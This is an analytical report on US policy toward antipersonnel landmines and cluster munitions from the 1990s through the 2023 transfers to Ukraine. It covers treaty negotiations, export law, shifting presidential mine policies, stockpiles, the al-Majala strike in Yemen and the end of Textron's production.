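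NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia over Kosovo began in the same month that the Mine Ban Treaty came into force. Human Rights Watch pointed out during the war that every NATO member except the United States and Turkey had signed the treaty, so nearly all the allies had renounced weapons such as Gator. Air Force officials told Human Rights Watch in April 1999 that American war plans still included possible use of antipersonnel mines, and a State Department official called them "an arrow in the quiver". The Institute for Policy Studies noted that American forces did not use their mixed mines in Kosovo, even though stopping enemy tanks was an important aim.

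The allies had no such objection to cluster bombs, and Britain and the Netherlands dropped them too. They made up 7 percent of the bombs dropped in the campaign but caused 18 to 30 percent of the civilian deaths, by Human Rights Watch's count. On 7 May NATO cluster bombs killed civilians in the city of Nis. Senior Defense Department officials told Human Rights Watch that within days the White House ordered American forces to stop using cluster bombs for the rest of the conflict. The White House did not announce the order. American forces apparently stopped using them at about that time, but British forces continued.

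In the 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, US Air Force planners decided against using cluster bombs because their inaccuracy and wide spread made harm to civilians likely. One aircraft dropped two anyway after a miscommunication. The decision came long before any treaty on the weapon and applied only to that campaign. American aircraft were dropping cluster bombs again in Afghanistan in October 2001.

For years it was unclear whether the United States had also scattered mines in Afghanistan. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines in Afghanistan* noted reports that bombers had dropped Gator mines on 10 October 2001, but the organization could not confirm them. The government settled the matter in June 2014, when a State Department spokesperson told reporters that officials were "aware of only one confirmed operational employment" since 1991, of one munition in Afghanistan in 2002. Until then, the Monitor,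 which quotes the briefing, had listed the Gulf War as the last American use.

That statement is the basis for the claim that the United States used one antipersonnel mine in more than two decades. The words "aware" and "confirmed" do not rule out unrecorded use, and the spokesperson did not identify the weapon or explain why troops had used it. Some American munitions contain several antipersonnel mines, though the Monitor and the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, understood the statement to mean a single mine. Even so, the statement is hard to reconcile with large-scale use of Gator, since one Air Force Gator bomb releases 22 antipersonnel mines. Reports in 2009 and 2010 that American troops in Afghanistan were using Claymores do not change the count, since American doctrine had long prohibited using them with tripwires outside Korea.

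Cluster munition use was far heavier in Iraq than in the other two wars. Artillery and rockets, as well as aircraft, delivered the 1.8 million submunitions in three weeks. The Pentagon put the dud rate of most of its submunitions at 2 to 6 percent, based on tests of stored and newly made batches, but its earlier documents had given much higher rates for the most common types. At 2 to 6 percent, the strikes in Iraq would have left 36,000 to 108,000 duds. In its review of the fighting, the Army's Third Infantry Division listed cluster munitions among the "relics" and "losers".

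The 2004 white paper looks odd beside these figures. The administration was about to require every American mine to destroy itself or go dead, because lingering explosives kill civilians. Yet only 30,990 of the 728 million submunitions that the Pentagon reported to Congress that year had self-destruct devices, about four in every 100,000. The white paper described mines as the only conventional weapons that stay lethal for a time "when functioning as designed". That wording excludes dud submunitions, which have malfunctioned but can still kill someone who picks them up.

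The three wars therefore allow a comparison of how one state used the two weapons. The United States, often fighting with the same allies, left almost all its antipersonnel mines in storage but fired many cluster munitions. Most of those allies had already banned mines but not yet cluster munitions. Stigma is one possible explanation for the difference. Another is that the weapons have different uses, since mines slow an enemy who has yet to arrive and cluster munitions strike one who is already there.

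### The Oslo Process and Article 21

Norway led the Oslo Process, the negotiations in 2007 and 2008 that produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions. They followed the 2006 war in Lebanon, where Israel dropped around 1,800 cluster bombs containing more than 1.2 million bomblets, according to a New York Times report quoted in The Intercept's *NYT Claims U.S. Abides by Cluster Bomb Treaty*. Israel had used American-supplied weapons. As with mines ten years earlier, willing governments negotiated among themselves without waiting for the major military powers.

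The United States did not attend the 2008 conference on cluster munitions even as an observer, though in 1997 it had gone to the final conference on mines and tried to change the text. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, told Leahy in September 2008 that cluster munitions were "an integral part" of American and many allied operations, and that giving them up would endanger soldiers' lives. He added that no substitutes existed and that some alternatives might do more damage. His point was that a commander without cluster munitions might need many large high-explosive shells to hit the same spread-out target. That could be true of damage during the attack, but the comparison leaves out the submunitions that fail to explode and can kill people later.

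American officials preferred to negotiate within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members included Russia and China. They said that members of that convention that had not joined the new treaty held about 90 percent of the world's cluster munitions. They argued that a weaker agreement covering those stocks might protect more people than a ban joined mainly by states with few of the weapons. Human Rights Watch answered that nobody could know the percentage, because most of the states concerned had never disclosed their holdings. It also counted 38 signatories of the new treaty among the 87 states that had possessed stocks. The American argument depended on the older convention's members reaching an agreement on cluster munitions, which they never did.

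The United States stayed out of the talks but was concerned about their outcome. Its main worry was interoperability, the ability of allied forces to operate together. Read strictly, a ban on assisting anyone with the weapon could have prohibited a member state's tanker crew from refuelling an American bomber carrying cluster bombs, or its staff officers from helping to plan the raid. American officials prepared a paper on the problem, visited several capitals and gave more than 100 governments their views on the draft.

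Interoperability also mattered to allies, many of whom had troops alongside Americans in Afghanistan. Many states said it mattered more than any other issue to whether they could sign. At the final round in Dublin in May 2008, very senior American officials reportedly raised the matter with their counterparts, and the negotiators agreed to add Article 21. It allows members to take part in military operations with non-members that might use cluster munitions, although the ban still applies to the members' own conduct. The Mine Ban Treaty has no such article.

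In a leaked cable of February 2009, American diplomats claimed much of the credit, writing that "it took high-level USG intervention" to keep the treaty from harming operations with NATO allies. A later edition of Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy* quotes the cable, one of 428 on cluster munitions that WikiLeaks had published by July 2012. Diplomats have an interest in reporting success to their own capital, so the cable is better evidence of what Washington wanted than of how much its pressure achieved.

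The Cluster Munition Coalition, the alliance of campaign groups behind the ban, called Article 21 politically motivated and said it left unclear what help the treaty still forbids. The treaty nevertheless affected where the United States stored its cluster munitions. Norway raised the question of American cluster shells on its territory and offered to destroy them with its own, but the United States removed them in the spring of 2010. It also agreed to remove its stocks from Britain by the end of that year. What happened to stocks in other countries is less clear. In cables from late 2008, American diplomats named Italy, Spain and Qatar as places where the United States stored cluster munitions, and one wrote that Qatar might not know about them.

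### The Gates policy and the 1 percent limit

Gates signed a new cluster munition policy on 19 June 2008, about three weeks after negotiators in Dublin agreed on the text of the ban. The Pentagon released it on 9 July. He defended cluster munitions as "legitimate weapons with clear military utility" but promised that after 2018 American forces would use none that left more than 1 percent of their submunitions unexploded. Until then, a combatant commander, the head of a major regional or functional command, had to approve any use of a munition above that rate. The policy also required the services to remove surplus stocks from active inventory by June 2009.

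According to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, a munition had to meet the limit in combat and in the range of environments where troops meant to use it, not only in the laboratory. The only weapons that might have met it were the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, an air-dropped bomb whose submunitions detect vehicles, and a similar artillery shell. The Pentagon's 2004 figures listed 3,099 Sensor Fuzed Weapons among 5.5 million cluster munitions. The government would have given up more than 99.9 percent of its stock if it had kept to the policy.

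An earlier order, issued in January 2001 by William Cohen, Clinton's last defence secretary, required any submunition entering full production from fiscal year 2005 to have a dud rate below 1 percent. Older stocks were exempt, so the order did not prevent the use of unreliable types in Afghanistan and Iraq. Manufacturers struggled to meet the standard at an acceptable price. The Pentagon gave one rocket a waiver that allowed dud rates of up to 2 percent at middle ranges and 4 percent at others. Congress last funded new cluster munitions for American forces in the 2007 budget.

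Cohen's rule and the production gap show that the Pentagon had its own objections to duds well before the convention. American duds had killed American soldiers in 1991. The date of Gates's memorandum suggests, but does not prove, that the treaty hurried the next step. The ten-year delay resembles the nine-year deferral American negotiators wanted for mines in 1997. Officials said they needed the time to design and build replacements, so the promise again depended on weapons that did not yet exist. The Trump administration dropped the deadline in 2017, a year before it fell due.

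### The export law of 2009

Congress moved faster on sales to other countries. In December 2007, before the convention had a final text, a budget act banned exports of nearly all cluster munitions for one year. On 11 March 2009 President Barack Obama signed a budget law that renewed the ban.

The law allows a sale only if the submunitions leave no more than 1 percent unexploded "across the range of intended operational environments" and the buyer agrees to restrictions on their use. The buyer must agree to use them only against clearly defined military targets, and not where civilians are known to be present or normally live. In practice the first condition limited sales to the Sensor Fuzed Weapon. The second depended on how foreign armies used the weapons after delivery, which the United States could observe only with difficulty.

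In *US* (2009), Human Rights Watch welcomed the measure as a permanent ban, as did the measure's sponsors in Congress. Others argued that a clause in a budget law could bind only for the year the budget covered. Congress avoided the problem by repeating the clause every year.

The export ban was a much larger change than the number of new sales would suggest, because the United States had previously sent hundreds of thousands of cluster munitions, with tens of millions of submunitions, to at least 29 countries. Army lawyers concluded that one sale could go ahead because it predated the ban. The United Arab Emirates had agreed in 2007 to buy 780 rockets of the type that had received the waiver. A sale of 510 Sensor Fuzed Weapons to India, announced in September 2008, met the 1 percent condition on paper and included a promise not to use them where civilians were known to be present.

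Neither condition applied to American forces. Senators Leahy and Dianne Feinstein had introduced a bill to impose similar limits on American use, but it had not reached a vote by late 2010. Similarly, in the 1990s, Congress's ban on exporting mines had lasted, but its moratorium on using them never took effect. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch asked why American forces should be free to use weapons that Congress considered unacceptable in foreign hands.

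The public record shows no use of cluster munitions by American forces for more than six years after the invasion of Iraq. They still had the weapons available in at least one war, since a cable of December 2008 mentions "a very small stockpile" in Afghanistan.

### The strike at al-Majala

On 17 December 2009, nine months after Obama signed the export law, the United States fired cruise missiles at an alleged al-Qaeda training camp in al-Majala, a settlement in Abyan province in southern Yemen. The missiles were a version of the Tomahawk that carries 166 BLU-97 submunitions. Amnesty International identified at least one such missile, and Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor later put the number at five or more, which would mean at least 830 submunitions.

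The attack killed 55 people. Amnesty identified 41 of them as civilians: 21 children, 14 women and 6 men. Nobody cleared the duds, which killed four more civilians and wounded thirteen over the following two years. In January 2012 a boy carried a dud home, where it exploded, killing his father and injuring the boy and his two brothers. The families had received no compensation when Human Rights Watch investigated in 2013.

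The BLU-97 was not among the submunitions thought to meet the 1 percent standard, so American law would have barred its sale to a foreign army. Under the Gates policy, American forces could use it until the end of 2018 if a combatant commander approved. The United States may have chosen the weapon more because it was available than because it preferred submunitions. Officials told the New York Times in 2010 that cruise missiles were all they had at the time, because the CIA's armed drones were in use in Pakistan.

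Yemen's government claimed that its own forces had carried out the attack, and the United States did not confirm any role in it. The Intercept recounts that Abdulelah Haider Shaye, a Yemeni journalist, went to the site and found evidence that the weapons were American. Yemen later imprisoned him. Philip Luther of Amnesty said there were strong signs that the charges were false and that Shaye was in jail for speaking out about the American role.

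In June 2010 Amnesty published photographs of the wreckage, which showed a BLU-97, part of the propulsion system, and the mechanism that ejects the submunitions, found only in that version of the Tomahawk. The Cluster Munition Coalition asked the US government to confirm or deny the report and received no answer. In December WikiLeaks released a cable that the American embassy in Yemen had sent four days after the strike. According to the cable, Rashad al-Alimi, a Yemeni deputy prime minister, told the ambassador not to worry about American fragments at the sites, since Yemen could explain them away as equipment it had bought from the United States.

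## 2010 to 2022: policies changed with each president and no use was recorded

There is no public record of American forces using cluster munitions or antipersonnel mines between the al-Majala strike of December 2009 and mid-2022. In those years three presidents rewrote the policy on mines, and the Pentagon dropped its deadline for giving up unreliable cluster munitions. American companies and officials also supplied cluster bombs to Saudi Arabia, which led a coalition that used them in Yemen.

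### Obama's two announcements of 2014

Obama's administration began reviewing mine policy in 2009. According to Human Rights Watch (2014), 68 senators wrote to the president in May 2010 in support of the Mine Ban Treaty, one more than the two-thirds needed to approve it. The letter did not bind them to vote for the treaty, and Obama never asked for a vote.

The first result came on 27 June 2014, when American diplomats promised at a conference of the treaty's members in Maputo, Mozambique, that the United States would not produce or acquire any more antipersonnel mines, even to replace expiring ones. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the announcement added that the Pentagon would use computer simulations to study how to manage without the mines. The promise did not cover use, so Bush's rule still applied and American forces could scatter non-persistent mines anywhere in the world.

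On 23 September 2014, Obama committed American forces not to use antipersonnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula, and not to help anyone else outside Korea do what the treaty forbids (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2014). The government would also destroy any antipersonnel mines it did not need to defend South Korea. Unlike Bush, Obama made no exception for mines that self-destruct, so the limit also applied to mixed systems such as Gator. He formalised the policy in Presidential Policy Directive 37 in January 2016.

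Senator Leahy said that the September announcement "makes official what has been de facto U.S. practice", and he had said much the same about production in June. The record supports him, since American factories had made no antipersonnel mines since 1997 and the government had acknowledged only one use since 1991. Obama also revived Clinton's goal of joining the treaty but set no date.

The office of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs still called mines "a valuable tool", but it supported the June announcement because the policy protected "current capabilities" while the military looked for a substitute. Howard McKeon, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, called the pledge "an expensive solution in search of a nonexistent problem", as Space Daily reported. He argued that other countries' irresponsible use had caused the harm. His argument was fair about recent American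 use, but deminers in at least 28 countries had reported finding American-made mines, which the United States had exported in large numbers before 1992.

The reasons for the Korea exception had changed little since 1997. In a 2022 briefing, State Department official Stanley Brown still cited the treaty's ban on helping an ally to use mines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Antipersonnel Landmine Use Policy* (2022). James Hollingsworth, the former commander in Korea who had signed the 1996 letter against mines, thought their usefulness there was "minimal" and believed they would hinder the mobile warfare that American forces practised.

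### A stockpile with an expiry date

The Pentagon reported about 10.4 million antipersonnel mines in 2002 and an active stockpile of just over three million in 2014. A Pentagon document from 2010 suggests that most of the mines missing from the later figure had only moved to a different account, although Human Rights Watch described the drop as a significant reduction. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States Mine Ban Policy* reproduces part of the document.

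| Status in 2010 | Antipersonnel mines |
|---|---|
| Active stockpile | 3,265,170 |
| In the disposal account, presumably awaiting destruction | 6,528,568 |
| Formerly held in reserve for Korea | 520,050 |
| Unserviceable or suspect | 190,458 |
| Total | 10,504,246 |

The total is almost the same as the figure for 2002. By 2010 the military had taken most of its mines out of use but had apparently destroyed few. The active stockpile had fallen to about three million four years before Obama promised to destroy any mines not needed to defend South Korea. American officials gave the same round figure in 2022. They did not say how many mines that defence required, so outsiders could not tell whether the promise covered most of the stockpile or almost none of it.

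A plant in Oklahoma began freezing and breaking up ADAM artillery mines in 2004 and was due to finish in 2018. A contractor in Texas was due to finish destroying Gator and Volcano mines in 2020. The Monitor could not establish how many mines either had destroyed by the time the policy changed in 2020.

About nine in ten of the active mines were ADAMs, packed 36 to an artillery shell, and nearly half of the active stockpile was outside the United States. All of these mines depended on batteries, which can run down in storage and leave the mine useless. The Pentagon put the batteries' shelf life at 36 years, so it estimated in 2010 that the stockpile would expire between 2014 and 2033, with the last mines expiring 36 years after production ended in 1997. In 2014 its spokesman, Rear Admiral John Kirby, gave a somewhat later range, saying that the mines would start to decline in about ten years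 and be "completely unusable" ten years after that.

New batteries could have kept the mines in service, but an American official told Human Rights Watch in Maputo that the government would not install them. Production had stopped long before, but the promise to make no more mines still mattered because the existing ones would stop working. If later presidents kept the promise, the United States would have no working antipersonnel mines by the mid-2030s, even for Korea. Persistent mines with mechanical fuzes would have lasted longer, but Bush's policy had already ended their use.

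### Paying for alternatives

Estimates of what the United States spent on alternatives are rough. In 2014, Human Rights Watch put the total at more than $1 billion over twenty years, and in 2020 it put the total at about $2 billion. The Monitor repeats the higher figure but cites a document from July 2000, which cannot account for later spending. Human Rights Watch also gives a narrower, more useful figure of over $319 million between fiscal years 1999 and 2004.

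One of these projects, RADAM, would not have helped the United States join the treaty, because it would have combined existing antipersonnel and antivehicle mines in a new mixed system that the treaty also banned. The Pentagon cancelled it in fiscal year 2002 after spending $12.1 million and producing no munitions.

The main replacement that reached the troops was Spider, a set of small grenade launchers that soldiers place on the ground and fire by remote control. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for testing weapons, describes a field of up to 63 control units, each with up to six launchers. Sensors or lookouts detect someone approaching, and a soldier decides whether to fire. The original design had an automatic mode in which the victim would have set off the weapon, making it a mine under the treaty. The Army removed that mode by about the end of 2008, although Bush's policy still allowed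 it, and then paid for research into ways to make up for the loss.

Spider's development had cost $135 million by 2004, when the Army planned to buy 290,000 munitions for another $513 million, according to an Associated Press report cited in Defense Industry Daily's *Along Came A Spider*. DOT&E found Spider effective and lethal when its operators communicated well and had clear rules for opening fire, but hard to keep working in the field. Soldiers later used it in combat. It could not fully replace a mine because someone had to keep watch and be ready to fire at any hour. The Army cancelled a related system, Scorpion.

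Obama's policy influenced the next project, a replacement for Gator. Shephard Media's *US Army tests Spider 1A (video)* quotes the project's manager, Lieutenant Colonel O'Neal Williams, as saying the Army was "going away from land mines based on the national landmine policy". DVIDS's *An open forum among government and industry competitors yielded new insights* describes a system that a commander could arm, fire or switch off remotely, for example to let friendly vehicles through. Policy required a human to decide whether to fire antipersonnel munitions.

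*A new way of thinking* (Stark, 2017), an article from the Army's acquisition centre, said the Mine Ban Treaty had caused "a major capability gap" in controlling terrain. The treaty did not bind the United States, so it could have had this effect only through American policy. By 2019 the Army was planning networked minefields that troops could scatter in minutes and later collect and reuse, and that commanders could follow by satellite, according to *Army researchers building smart landmines for future combat* (Military Times, 2019).

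### Trump's policy of 2020

President Donald Trump cancelled Obama's directive on 31 January 2020. The Department of Defense's *Landmine Policy* explained that he had decided the defence secretary should set the rules for mines, as for other conventional weapons.

The defence secretary, Mark Esper, issued new rules the same day in the Department of Defense's *DoD Policy on Landmines* (2020). They restored Bush's distinction between persistent and non-persistent mines, and allowed American forces to use non-persistent mines anywhere "in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances". A combatant commander could approve their use and inform the secretary afterwards, whereas earlier policies had required a decision by the president. Every mine had to self-destruct within 30 days and have a backup that deactivated it, and some would have timers as short as two hours. Esper also allowed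 the services to develop and buy new non-persistent mines, and told planners to include mines in their war plans.

Esper's argument was about large wars, in which mines can delay a bigger army, force it onto ground where other weapons can hit it, and stop it from outflanking the defenders, all with few soldiers. A Pentagon study completed in 2018 had concluded that the restrictions left a "critical capability gap". Officials who presented the policy mentioned Russia and China as possible opponents.

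*Trump Administration Authorizes U.S. Military Use of Non-persistent Landmines* (2020), a note in the American Journal of International Law, recounts a press conference with Victorino Mercado, the acting assistant secretary responsible for the policy. A reporter asked him for any case in the previous four years in which the lack of mines had put American troops at a severe disadvantage. He replied, "No, I think it's a matter of risk." When asked what would count as an exceptional circumstance, he said that "war is exceptional", which left commanders with wide discretion.

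The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Antipersonnel Landmine Use Policy* (2021) speculated that incidents in Afghanistan in 2019 and at Manda Bay in Kenya in 2020 might have prompted the change. But according to *U.S. to Allow Expanded Landmine Use* (Abramson, 2020), Mercado did not foresee using mines in Afghanistan, Kenya, Niger or Syria. Two weeks after the announcement, Pentagon officials told campaigners that they did not intend to lay mines around American bases in Iraq or Afghanistan.

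The Pentagon also claimed that an American mine had a six in a million chance of remaining active after its set period. At that rate, probably no more than one of the 117,634 mines scattered in the Gulf War would have remained active. The 67,000 tests that the Bush administration reported in 2004 were too few to establish such a low rate on their own. The Pentagon may have multiplied the chance that a timer fails by the chance that the backup fails, but it did not publish the studies behind the number.

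The European Union, whose members had all joined the treaty, said that the policy "undermines the global norm" and called the use of antipersonnel mines by anyone unacceptable. The Pentagon replied that it would not press allies to change their own policies. Six Democrats running for president, including Joe Biden, promised to reverse the decision.

### Biden's reversal in 2022

Biden took office in January 2021 but left the policy in force for another 17 months. On 6 April 2021 a Pentagon spokesman, Mike Howard, told reporters that the policy "remains unchanged" and that mines were still vital. Later that day the department's press secretary, John Kirby, said that officials were examining Esper's decision, according to Roque's *Pentagon's 2020 landmine policy set to stay for now*, published by the defence publisher Janes. Two days later the American ambassador to the United Nations, Linda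 Thomas-Greenfield, said that Biden intended to reverse the policy.

He did so on 21 June 2022. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2022) again limited the use of antipersonnel mines to Korea and promised to destroy stocks not needed there. It also went beyond Obama's announcements: it ruled out developing new antipersonnel mines, and it ruled out transferring any to other countries except for work on detecting, clearing or destroying them.

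Military leaders had wanted to keep the mines available. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told senators in April 2022 that mines were "very effective used in combat". A State Department official later said that Milley and the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, had been able to put their case to the White House, "but this was the decision". *New U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Policy Adopted* (2022), another note in the same law journal, reports both statements and counts the new policy as the fifth change in five administrations. Russia had invaded Ukraine four months before the new policy, and American officials contrasted the policy with Russia's use of mines there.

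| | Obama, 2014 | Trump, 2020 | Biden, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Antipersonnel mines only in Korea | Non-persistent mines anywhere, in major wars or exceptional circumstances | Antipersonnel mines only in Korea |
| Production | No production or purchase | Non-persistent mines allowed | No development, production or purchase |
| Transfer | No new rule, but no help outside Korea with anything the treaty bans | Only as American law allows | None, except for detection, clearance or destruction |
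| Stockpile | Destroy what Korea does not require | Keep non-persistent mines and continue disposing of persistent ones | Destroy what Korea does not require |
| Who may authorize use | The president | A combatant commander | Not stated in the public fact sheet |

All three policies were executive decisions, so a later president could cancel them without congressional approval. According to the Department of War, as the Pentagon is now called, Trump later did so again when he rescinded the memorandum that contained Biden's policy.

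Practice changed far less than policy. The 2020 policy permitted the United States to acquire mines, but officials said at the outset that the existing stock was large enough and that they saw no immediate need to restart production. The Monitor found that the United States bought none under that permission, and the defence budget for fiscal year 2023 contained no money for antipersonnel mines.

The Army kept developing new mine systems. In April 2021 it was moving ahead with one that attacks vehicles from above, according to Roque. The Pentagon had also increased funding for the Gator replacement for fiscal year 2020. Human Rights Watch could not tell whether the new designs would include a mode that lets the victim set them off. Esper's memorandum allowed such weapons but also encouraged the services to look at systems that soldiers can switch on and off remotely.

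### The weaker cluster munition protocol that failed

American diplomats still preferred to deal with cluster munitions in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2011 its members considered a draft protocol that would have regulated the weapon without banning it. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States Cluster Munition Ban Policy* (2022) lists the main terms, which the United States supported:

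- a ban on using or transferring cluster munitions made before 1980
- an exemption for munitions with a dud rate of no more than 1 percent, as stated by the manufacturer, and for those with one of several other safeguards
- a transition period of twelve years, during which states could continue to use all their cluster munitions

The draft protocol would have placed some limits on countries that had accepted none, but a manufacturer's figure is weak protection. It would also have let states use unreliable munitions until at least 2023, while the United States had set its own deadline, in the 2008 Gates policy, at the end of 2018.

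States that had joined the 2008 ban had little reason to accept a second agreement that permitted much of what they had just prohibited. The forum makes decisions by consensus, and its members did not adopt the draft. The United States proposed no further work on the subject there, which left the Convention on Cluster Munitions as the only treaty devoted to the weapon.

The government continued to deny that the cluster munition convention affected countries outside it. The United States attended Mine Ban Treaty meetings as an observer from 2009, but never attended a meeting of the cluster munition convention. In October 2019 American diplomats told a United Nations committee that they did not accept that the convention "represents an emerging norm".

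### Saudi Arabia, Yemen and the end of Textron's production

In May 2011 the Pentagon agency that manages arms sales confirmed that the Sensor Fuzed Weapon was the only cluster munition that met the 1 percent dud-rate limit in the 2009 export law. The version on sale was the CBU-105, made by Textron Systems. It carries ten submunitions, so it does not qualify for the convention's exemption for weapons with fewer than ten, whatever its dud rate.

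Between 2008 and 2015 the government agreed to sell CBU-105s to India, Oman, Saudi Arabia (in 2012), Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. Each buyer had to accept the export law's conditions on use, including limits on use near civilians.

A Saudi-led military coalition dropped CBU-105s in Yemen's civil war in 2015 and 2016. Reports that the weapons had landed in civilian areas raised doubts about whether the coalition was respecting the conditions. In May 2016 a senior Pentagon official admitted that the clause on how the buyer could use the weapons was "incomplete" in the Saudi agreement and "a handful of other cases". The Obama administration suspended deliveries of cluster munitions to Saudi Arabia that month.

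Between 2015 and 2017, the coalition used cluster munitions supplied by the United States, which also gave it logistical support during that time. Because American forces did not drop the bombs themselves, a count limited to American strikes would miss this involvement.

On 30 August 2016 Textron told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had stopped making the CBU-105. It cited falling orders and said "the current political environment has made it difficult" to get approval for sales. Textron was the last American company producing cluster munitions. The United States had not budgeted for new ones since 2007, so the business depended on foreign buyers. The last notice to Congress of a planned sale was in July 2015, ten months before the Saudi suspension, so orders were probably already falling by then.

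Campaigners had also protested against Textron and urged investors to sell its shares. Neither reason in the filing mentions them, but although a company may not mislead investors in a filing, it doesn't have to list everything that influenced it, and few companies would want to credit their critics. The bomb was a small product for a group that owned Cessna and Bell, so even modest damage to its reputation could have outweighed the profit. But there is no evidence of how much the protests or share sales harmed Textron, and the company had continued to fill orders through years of opposition from campaigners.

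Lost sales are therefore the better-supported explanation. Public criticism contributed to that loss, because reports of civilian harm in Yemen made officials and members of Congress less willing to approve exports. The most important pressure on Textron seems to have come through the government rather than its shareholders.

Two other companies showed some concern about being linked to the weapon. In April 2020 a Lockheed Martin executive said that the company made no cluster munitions "as defined in the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions", a treaty that its main customer, the US government, rejected. In January 2021 Northrop Grumman announced that it would leave a government contract to test how well stored cluster munitions were ageing. It had acquired that work by buying another firm and did not make the weapons itself, so it probably lost little by leaving. Foreign demand for the CBU-105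 cannot explain either company's position.

Textron's decision ended American production without any change in the law. In December 2018 the Pentagon said it was "not aware of any U.S. industry production of cluster munitions", but the government had done nothing to prevent a company from starting again.

### The 2017 policy and the missed deadline

By late 2017 the Pentagon had about a year left before the Gates policy would have made almost its entire cluster munition stockpile unusable. On 30 November Patrick Shanahan, the deputy defence secretary, cancelled the deadline and did not set a new one. Combatant commanders could still approve the use of old munitions with higher dud rates to "meet immediate warfighting demand", and could also accept transfers of them to their forces.

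Shanahan argued that there had been "important changes in the global security environment" and that American forces needed an advantage in the quality and quantity of their weapons. He also repeated Gates's claim that the alternatives might do more damage. This reasoning fits a war against large formations of troops and vehicles spread over open ground, such as a North Korean invasion of the South, but it fits poorly with the wars the United States was then fighting, mostly against small groups of insurgents.

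Supply was also a problem, because the government had not finished replacing the old munitions in the ten years it had given itself. Cancelling the deadline avoided a gap in the arsenal but removed the pressure to finish replacing them. Senator Leahy accused the Pentagon of "perpetuating the use of an indiscriminate weapon".

Shanahan's policy was stricter about new purchases, although the 1 percent limit became only one of three ways to qualify. The Pentagon could also buy a munition that fell outside the definition in the Convention on Cluster Munitions, a treaty the United States had rejected. The third option set no maximum dud rate but required submunitions to have certain safety features, including an electronic self-destruct device and a power source that ran out within 15 minutes.

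Some of the first replacements met that standard. From fiscal year 2019 to 2021, the Army bought 3,676 BONUS artillery shells from a Swedish company for $209 million. Each shell releases two submunitions that search for vehicles. The convention, to which Sweden is a party, exempts such weapons. Lockheed Martin was producing a rocket with a single warhead that bursts into metal fragments and leaves no submunitions behind.

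Large stocks of the old weapons remained. In March 2019 the Pentagon had about 94,000 tons of cluster munitions in its disposal account and another 203,000 tons in the United States outside that account, so less than a third of this tonnage was set aside for destruction.

### Habit or lack of occasion

Restraint may have become a habit in these years, one that commanders and officials followed even when the written rules allowed more. Human Rights Watch came close to this view in 2014, when it argued that American forces had fought many kinds of wars without antipersonnel mines and that the Mine Ban Treaty had helped keep them from using the weapon by stigmatizing it. An article in Just Security made the same argument in almost the same words. Alternatively, American forces may have had no occasion to use the weapons, in which case the rules made little difference.

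The lack of recorded mine use under the 2020 policy proves very little. The policy lasted less than 29 months, and in that time American forces fought no large ground war and were often preparing to leave Afghanistan. The policy's supporters had also predicted that mines would not be used. Mercado said at the start that he did not expect to use them in the wars then under way, and the memorandum reserved them for major wars and exceptional cases.

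For the same reason, the lack of purchases is weak evidence. Officials thought they had enough mines, most of which would still work for several years, and a new weapon takes longer than two budgets to design and buy. The Army's interest in remote control is somewhat better evidence of habit, because the Army had dropped Spider's automatic mode while the rules still allowed it. But soldiers also had practical reasons to want a minefield they could switch off, as their fear of their own mines in 1991 had shown.

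The years from 2010 to September 2014 are more informative because American commanders in Afghanistan had many outposts to defend and Bush's policy allowed them to use non-persistent mines. There is no record that they did. But their troops patrolled the land around those outposts every day, often among villagers, so the mines would have endangered the troops themselves.

Cluster munitions provide a harder test, because commanders could use the old types throughout this period. The Gates policy allowed their use until the end of 2018, and the 2017 policy let it continue. The United States carried out thousands of air strikes in these years, and in 2016 the Air Force said that it had dropped no cluster munitions on the Islamic State in Iraq, Libya or Syria. Some of the group's convoys and camps in open desert would have been suitable targets. But American forces also had plenty of guided bombs,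 and many Islamic State fighters were in towns, where cluster munitions would have been especially dangerous to civilians.

The statements of military leaders are hard to reconcile with the idea that not using mines had become a settled habit. The Joint Chiefs called mines valuable in 2014, the Pentagon obtained permission to use them again in 2020, and Milley defended them in 2022. The military would not have made this effort to keep mines if it had stopped thinking of them as usable. Esper also had to instruct planners to include mines, which suggests that Obama's policy had changed their plans but not the military's view of the weapon.

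Civilian officials were just as careful to keep cluster munitions available. In March 2022, a few days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Thomas-Greenfield told the United Nations that such weapons "have no place on the battlefield". The Biden administration then backed away from her remark and left the 2017 policy in force.

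## 2023 to 2026: cluster munitions sent to Ukraine and bought from Israel

On 7 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that it would send cluster munitions to Ukraine, sixteen months after its ambassador condemned them at the United Nations. The first deliveries were 155 mm artillery shells from American stocks. Each shell releases dozens of small grenades that can pierce thin armour and throw fragments at soldiers.

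### The shell shortage and the disputed dud rate

Ukraine was then attacking Russian trenches in the south and east, and was firing ordinary shells faster than Western factories could replace them. Biden told CNN that both Ukraine and the United States were running low on ammunition. His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, presented the cluster shells as a stopgap until factories could make enough ordinary ones. The Pentagon had large numbers of cluster shells in storage that its own troops were not using.

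The administration also argued on tactical grounds that the weapons would be "useful especially against dug-in Russian positions", as quoted in Truthdig's *New US Cluster Bombs Pose ‘Severe, Foreseeable Dangers’*. A shell that scatters dozens of grenades is more likely than a single-warhead shell to drop an explosive into a trench.

Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's head of policy, promised to send only shells with a dud rate of 2.35 percent or less. He put the rate for Russian cluster munitions at 30 to 40 percent. The Pentagon said its figure came from five tests between 1998 and 2020, but it did not publish them. The New York Times reported that the shells contained an older type of grenade known to fail 14 percent of the time or more.

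The Pentagon's unpublished tests are weak support for its claimed dud rate, because its own earlier documents gave much higher rates for the most common submunitions. The comparison with Russia was also inconclusive, because Ukrainian farmers and deminers would face American duds in addition to Russian ones, and the total would depend on how many shells Ukraine fired as well as on the dud rate.

### Ukraine's promises and the way around the export law

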